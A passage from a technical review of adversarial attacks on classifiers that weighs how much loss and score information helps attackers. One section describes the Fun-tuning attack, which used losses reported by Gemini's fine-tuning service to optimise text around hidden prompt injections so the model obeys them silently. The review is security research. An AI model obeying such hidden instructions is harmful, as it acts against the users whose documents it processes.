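*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) allows a closer comparison because it tests one method with both labels and probabilities. The method trains a small surrogate on the target's answers, attacks the surrogate, tests the result on the target, and repeats. It succeeded on every image in both cases, using between about 290 and 490 queries. With probabilities, the average $\ell_\infty$ change to the image was smaller than with labels by 20 and 13 per cent for two ImageNet targets, and by 8 and 29 per cent for two CIFAR-10 targets. Part of this difference may come from the attack loss, which also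 differed between the two cases. The absolute sizes need caution too, because some of the averages exceed the paper's stated limit.

Success rates are a worse guide to how these attacks compare than the sizes of the changes they make to images. In the same paper, Square Attack succeeded on only 26 per cent of images against an ImageNet vision transformer, while the label-only attack GeoDA succeeded on all of them. But Square Attack could change each image by at most 0.25, whereas GeoDA could make changes of any size, which averaged 0.19.

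The scores therefore help, but much less than the tenfold saving in the early comparisons suggests. None of these attackers needed to know which loss the developer had minimised.

### Loss values from a fine-tuning service

A language model is a classifier too. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and developers train it with cross-entropy on the token that actually follows. For an answer of several tokens, the losses add up:

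$$L(y \mid x) = -\sum_{i} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the answer as a whole has a probability of 0.01 and a loss of about 4.6. An attacker who wants the model to give that answer looks for an input that lowers the loss.

Many companies that sell access to language models no longer return these probabilities, or return only a few, partly to prevent such attacks. But several also offer fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies example inputs with the desired answers and the company trains the model further on them. The company reports the training loss to the customer. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fun-tuning* that the losses Google's service reported for its Gemini models could guide an attack.

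The attack is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a document or web page that a user asks the model to process. The attacker surrounds the instruction with extra text chosen to make the model obey it. The length of this text is limited, just as a perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can change an image.

The reported losses were noisy. Google did not document how it computed them, and they differed from the answer's log-probability by an amount that depended on the input, which made it harder for an attacker to compare inputs. The difference hardly mattered for long answers. For short ones, the input with the lowest reported loss was usually among the best few of ten candidates, but often not the very best. The service also shuffled its reports. The researchers could recover the exact order, but for efficiency they used an approximate method that got about 7 to 8 per cent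 of the positions wrong. Their attack worked even though they never learned the full formula, making it the clearest case of loss values being useful to someone who does not know the loss function.

Labunets and colleagues reran the attack with random numbers in place of the losses to find out how much the losses contributed. They used 40 injections from PurpleLlama, a public benchmark, and counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the attacker's answer without mentioning the hidden instruction.

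| Attack | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection, no added text | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Added text chosen using random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Added text chosen using reported losses | 82.0% | 65.3% |

The headline success rates of 65 and 82 per cent overstate the effect of the losses. Added text raised success by about 38 to 40 points over the original injections, but nearly half of that gain also appeared when random numbers replaced the losses. Even this blind search helped, partly because the researchers kept the best result found for each injection at any point in the search, so more attempts meant more chances of success. The losses added about 21 points on each model.

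That 21-point difference is a better estimate of the added value than most studies provide, because everything else stayed the same. It could still be too high, because the blind search took only 15 minutes per injection, while the guided search took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash. An attacker without losses could have made many more attempts in the same time. But on Gemini 1.0 Pro the blind search hardly improved as it went on, which suggests that extra attempts would not have made up the difference. The test used only 40 injections, so 21 points is about eight injections. The reported standard deviations, around 4 points, measure variation between repeated scorings, not variation due to the choice of injections.

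The advantage was also largely specific to the model that had supplied the losses. Labunets and colleagues tried the finished texts on other Gemini models. On the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, texts found with the losses from 1.5 Flash succeeded 89.0 per cent of the time, while texts found without them succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time. Across all the transfers to a different model, the losses added between 0 and 11 percentage points to the success rate.

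### Restrictions, and when the number is worth having

The researchers told Google about the attack in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted some customer-controlled settings so that customers could no longer match reported losses to individual inputs. OpenAI had tightened one of its own settings around January 2025, before the researchers reported anything to it. Other services still differed in April 2025 in how much control they gave customers, so Google's change can't be taken as an industry-wide fix. Labunets and colleagues doubt that services can make such limits very strict, because honest customers use the same settings and reported losses to train their models well.

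A reported loss is most valuable to an attacker who otherwise sees only labels or text, provided the loss is for a single input. It lets them tell whether a failed attempt came close to succeeding. In a fine-tuning service, the customer also chooses the answer the model is scored on, so an attacker can request the loss on the answer they want the model to give. This is the targeted form of cross-entropy, which stays informative when the model is confident in a different answer.

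If the service already returns the relevant probabilities, the reported loss is redundant because the attacker can compute it from them. The loss is also less informative, because with several classes the same cross-entropy can result from a correct or an incorrect prediction. An attacker who has the probabilities can tell which case applies and switch to a margin loss, which the reported loss alone doesn't allow.

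## What does a comparison of published attacks show?

Each experiment so far compared a few attacks under one set of conditions. Fenaux and Kerschbaum instead recorded what each published attack assumes the attacker knows and compared the reported success rates, without running any attacks themselves. They gathered 83 papers, most of them from 2022 or later, and narrowed them to 20 by quality and relevance. The comparison covers untargeted attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and uses numbers from only nine of the 20 papers.

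According to the survey, training information matters little to an attacker with full access and is essential to transfer attacks. The first claim agrees with the earlier argument that someone who has the parameters doesn't need the loss. Both claims may well be right, but the survey's figures are poor evidence for either.

### Ranking what attackers know

The survey describes an attacker's knowledge as access to "information extraction oracles", imaginary machines that the attacker can query. One returns the target model's parameters, another returns the model's scores for a submitted image, and another returns only the label. The oracles fall into four categories: model, data, training and defence.

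Within a category, one oracle dominates another if an attacker can compute the second's answers from the first's in reasonable computing time. Scores dominate labels because an attacker can get the label by picking the highest score but cannot recover the scores from the label. Parameters dominate scores and architecture together. Neither labels nor architecture dominates the other, so the ordering is partial.

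The strongest training oracle returns the complete procedure that produced the target. Weaker oracles return a set of procedures that share a property, such as the use of cross-entropy. An attacker who knows only the loss knows that the real procedure is in that set.

This scheme treats the loss as a separate item, which Biggio and Roli's list did not. But it ranks information by what an attacker can derive from it, not by how much it helps. An attacker who knows the parameters and the loss ranks above one who knows only the parameters, even if knowing the loss never helps to fool the classifier on a single extra image. Only attack success rates can show how much the loss helps.

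### The score

Fenaux and Kerschbaum count every wrong answer as a success, including on images that the classifier got wrong before anyone altered them. To allow for those, they square the error rate under attack and subtract the square of the clean error rate, meaning the error rate on unaltered images. If an attack raises a network's error from 15.08 to 46.99 per cent, the score is

$$0.4699^2 - 0.1508^2 \approx 0.2208 - 0.0227 \approx 0.198$$

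Fenaux and Kerschbaum introduced their score, $a^2 - b^2$, because plain success rates favour attacks on poor classifiers, but the score still favours them. It equals $(a-b)(a+b)$, which is the increase in error rate multiplied by the sum of the error rates with and without the attack. The same increase therefore gives a higher score on a classifier that was worse to begin with. For example, ACG, one attack in the survey, raised average error from 39.3 to 68.5 per cent on defended ImageNet networks and from 12.5 to 41.7 per cent on defended CIFAR-10 networks. The increase was 29.2 percentage points in both cases, but the score was 0.314 on ImageNet and 0.160 on CIFAR-10.

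### Several attacks on one network

The survey's most direct white-box comparison is between two attacks on what is almost certainly the same CIFAR-10 network. Its developers trained it with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy loss, based on how far an allowed change to the image can shift the predicted probabilities.

The survey lists the SSAH attack as using no training information and the A3 attack as using the loss function. SSAH reached an error rate of 21.32 per cent, and A3 reached 46.99 per cent. Fenaux and Kerschbaum doubt that the loss function explains such a large gap, and think it more likely that SSAH makes poor use of the information it has.

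The original papers support that doubt. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) designed SSAH, presented in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, to change images in ways that people can't see. The attack does not use the network's final classification layer. It pushes the image's features away from their original values and towards those of the most dissimilar image in the same batch, while a penalty confines the changes to edges and fine texture. There was therefore little reason to expect it to cause as many errors as possible.

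A3 was built to do exactly that. It is short for Adaptive Auto Attack, and is a different thing from Yao and colleagues' similarly named search tool. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, describe it and also report how ordinary PGD did on the TRADES network. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, report the result for ACG. Together with a Carlini–Wagner attack that Luo and colleagues ran, this gives five attacks to compare:

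| Attack on the TRADES network | Run by | What the attacker optimises | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 15.08% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Luo and colleagues | logit margin and size of change | 18.76% |
| SSAH | Luo and colleagues | feature similarity and visibility | 21.32% |
| PGD | Liu and colleagues | logit margin | 45.98% |
| A3 | Liu and colleagues | logit margin | 46.99% |
| ACG | Yamamura and colleagues | logit margin | 47.18% |

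The budgets were almost identical, at 0.031 for PGD and A3 and 8/255 (about 0.0314) for the others. PGD with a margin loss, which uses no training information under the survey's own rule, came within about one point of A3. The Carlini–Wagner attack also uses a logit margin but did worse than SSAH, probably because it tries to keep the change small as well. On this network, then, the results depended on whether the attacker used the budget to cause errors or to stay inconspicuous.

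### Which losses did the attackers use?

The table shows that neither A3 nor ACG uses the target's loss function, although the survey lists them as the only two white-box attacks in its evaluation that do. Liu and colleagues used a margin loss for every attack in their experiments. Yamamura and colleagues used the same loss and reported results for the DLR loss in an appendix. Neither the margin loss nor the DLR loss is the TRADES objective or the cross-entropy inside it. Both teams also attacked dozens of other defended networks, trained in many different ways, without changing the attack loss for each one.

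Both entries should be "none" under the survey's own rule. Once they are corrected, no attacker in the white-box comparison is listed as knowing the training loss, so there is none to compare with the others. Tests on the undefended networks couldn't have shown much benefit from knowing it anyway, because white-box attacks already fooled those networks between 97 and 100 per cent of the time on average.

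Fenaux and Kerschbaum also compare A3 and ACG on twelve defended CIFAR-10 networks (they write eleven, but their table lists twelve). The networks' error averaged 42.13 per cent under A3 and 41.70 per cent under ACG. Fenaux and Kerschbaum suggest the small difference could come from the information used or from the algorithms. Both attacks maximised the same function, so knowledge of the loss can't explain the difference.

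Differences in search can easily produce a gap of 0.43 points. A3 records which starting directions led to successful attacks in its first round and uses similar ones more often later. It also stops attacking the images with the lowest loss and uses the saved steps on the rest. Liu and colleagues tested the method of choosing starting directions alone by adding it to PGD, with the margin loss and the number of attack steps unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.0 points on three networks, and from 52.98 to 38.08 per cent on a fourth.

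ACG changes the direction of each step by combining the current gradient with the previous direction. Yamamura and colleagues compared it with Auto-PGD on 64 defended networks, again with the same loss and the same number of steps and restarts. ACG did better on 63 of them, usually by less than a point but once by 6.1 points.

Part of the reason is that ACG switches the wrong class it targets during an attack. On CIFAR-10 it switched at least once on 42 per cent of images, against 1 per cent for Auto-PGD. On the images where only ACG succeeded, its final target class nearly always differed from Auto-PGD's. A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024), improved on ACG by adjusting only the direction and length of its steps.

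### A transfer attack that seems to match full access

More surprisingly, the survey claims that transfer attacks may be nearly as strong as white-box ones if the attacker has enough data and training information. Its main example on defended networks is AEG, from *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020).

AEG trains two networks against each other. A generator $g$ takes an image $x$, its label $y$ and some random noise $z$, and produces an altered image within the budget. A classifier $f$ learns to label the altered images correctly:

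$$\max_g \min_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)),\, y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\ell(f(x),\, y)\big]$$

The second average is over ordinary images that resemble the target's training data, and it keeps $f$ accurate on them. After training, the attacker runs the generator once on each image and submits the result to the target, which the attacker has never queried before.

The survey gives AEG's average error rate on five defended CIFAR-10 networks as 47.52 per cent. That is a misprint, since the five values average 42.52:

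| Target | Clean error | Error under AEG | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ensemble-trained | 16.8% | 52.2% | 35.4 |
| WideResNet, ensemble-trained | 12.8% | 49.9% | 37.1 |
| DenseNet-121, ensemble-trained | 21.5% | 41.4% | 19.9 |
| Inception-v3, ensemble-trained | 14.8% | 47.5% | 32.7 |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 12.9% | 21.6% | 8.7 |
| Average | 15.8% | 42.5% | 26.8 |

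Fenaux and Kerschbaum report average scores of 0.167 for AEG, a transfer attack, and 0.163 and 0.160 for the white-box attacks A3 and ACG. They call these results very similar. AEG scores slightly higher only because its targets made more errors before the attack. On average, A3 raised its targets' error rates by 29.6 points, ACG by 29.2, and AEG by 26.8.

A bigger problem is that the attacks were tested on different networks. Four of the five networks AEG was tested on had ensemble adversarial training, in which the developer trains a network partly on adversarial examples made using other, fixed networks. A3 and ACG were tested on twelve networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, none of which were used to test AEG.

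The fifth row shows how much this matters. As reported earlier, white-box PGD raised the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' own network to 54.2 per cent. AEG reached 21.6 per cent on either the same network or a very similar one, so it added about a fifth as many errors. The twelve networks on which the survey compares A3 and ACG are all harder to fool, with error rates of at most 47.2 per cent, so AEG would probably have done badly against most of them.

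The survey also reports that the best transfer attack on CIFAR-10 comes within 7.3 points of the best white-box attack. The transfer attack, AEG, averaged 92.62 per cent and the white-box attack, SSAH, reached 99.96, both on undefended networks. Few dispute that transfer attacks can work very well on undefended networks, and this result has no bearing on defended ones.

### Is training information essential to transfer?

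Every transfer attacker in the survey's evaluation has some training information, so the evaluation offers no comparison with an attacker who has none. Fenaux and Kerschbaum rightly complain that papers on transfer attacks take this knowledge for granted and leave it out of their threat models. But they infer that it is essential largely from attackers' use of it to train surrogates. An attacker needs some training procedure to make a surrogate, but it doesn't have to be the target's. The experiments described earlier tested this directly by comparing matched and mismatched surrogates, and matching the target sometimes made the attack worse.

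AEG can't separate the effects of knowing the loss, the data and the architecture either. It represents the loss as $\ell$, the data as the reference images, and the architecture as the family of networks from which the attacker picks $f$. Bose and colleagues allow that family to reflect anything the attacker knows about the target, including its training method and regularisation.

They also work out a simple case in which the role of the loss is visible. For linear classifiers with two classes and the logistic loss, the best generator moves each image by

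$$-\,y\,\epsilon\;\mathrm{sign}(w^*)$$

where $w^*$ holds the weights of an adversarially trained classifier, none of them zero. This is the fast gradient sign step on a surrogate, so guessing the wrong loss would alter the attack only where it switched the sign of a weight.

The survey's figures suggest that data matters more than the training procedure. The BIA attack trains a generator on ImageNet photographs, and the survey lists its transfer versions as having the complete training function. BIA fooled ImageNet classifiers 93.48 per cent of the time, but the error rate was 47.19 per cent on a CIFAR-10 classifier, for which it had no suitable data. AEG, which had suitable data, averaged 92.62 per cent on undefended CIFAR-10 networks, although the survey lists it as having only the loss and the optimiser. Fenaux and Kerschbaum take this as a sign that training data is critical. That is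 reasonable, although the CIFAR-10 attacks also used different methods on different networks.

They overlooked another case that fits. The transfer version of SSAH had less information and fooled a VGG-16 network only 19.14 per cent of the time, but they set the result aside because SSAH seemed to do worse with more information. Luo and colleagues made those images on a small network trained on CIFAR-100, while the target was trained on ImageNet, so the attacker had neither the target's data nor its list of classes.

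The 19.14 per cent is also counted differently from the other figures in the survey. It can't include the photographs VGG-16 gets wrong without an attack, because those alone make up about 30 per cent of ImageNet. The fair baseline is random noise, which succeeded 10.20 per cent of the time in the same experiment.

Luo and colleagues also tried their attack, SSAH, on three commercial image classifiers without knowing anything about the models or their training data. They altered 200 ImageNet photographs using a ResNet-152 as the surrogate, then submitted them to each service. SSAH fooled Microsoft's classifier 18.70 per cent of the time, Baidu's 36.63 per cent and Tencent's 37.98 per cent. The Carlini–Wagner attack, run on the same surrogate, fooled Tencent's 21.71 per cent of the time. The choice of attack therefore made a difference of 16 percentage points against Tencent, with no change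 in what the attacker knew about the target.
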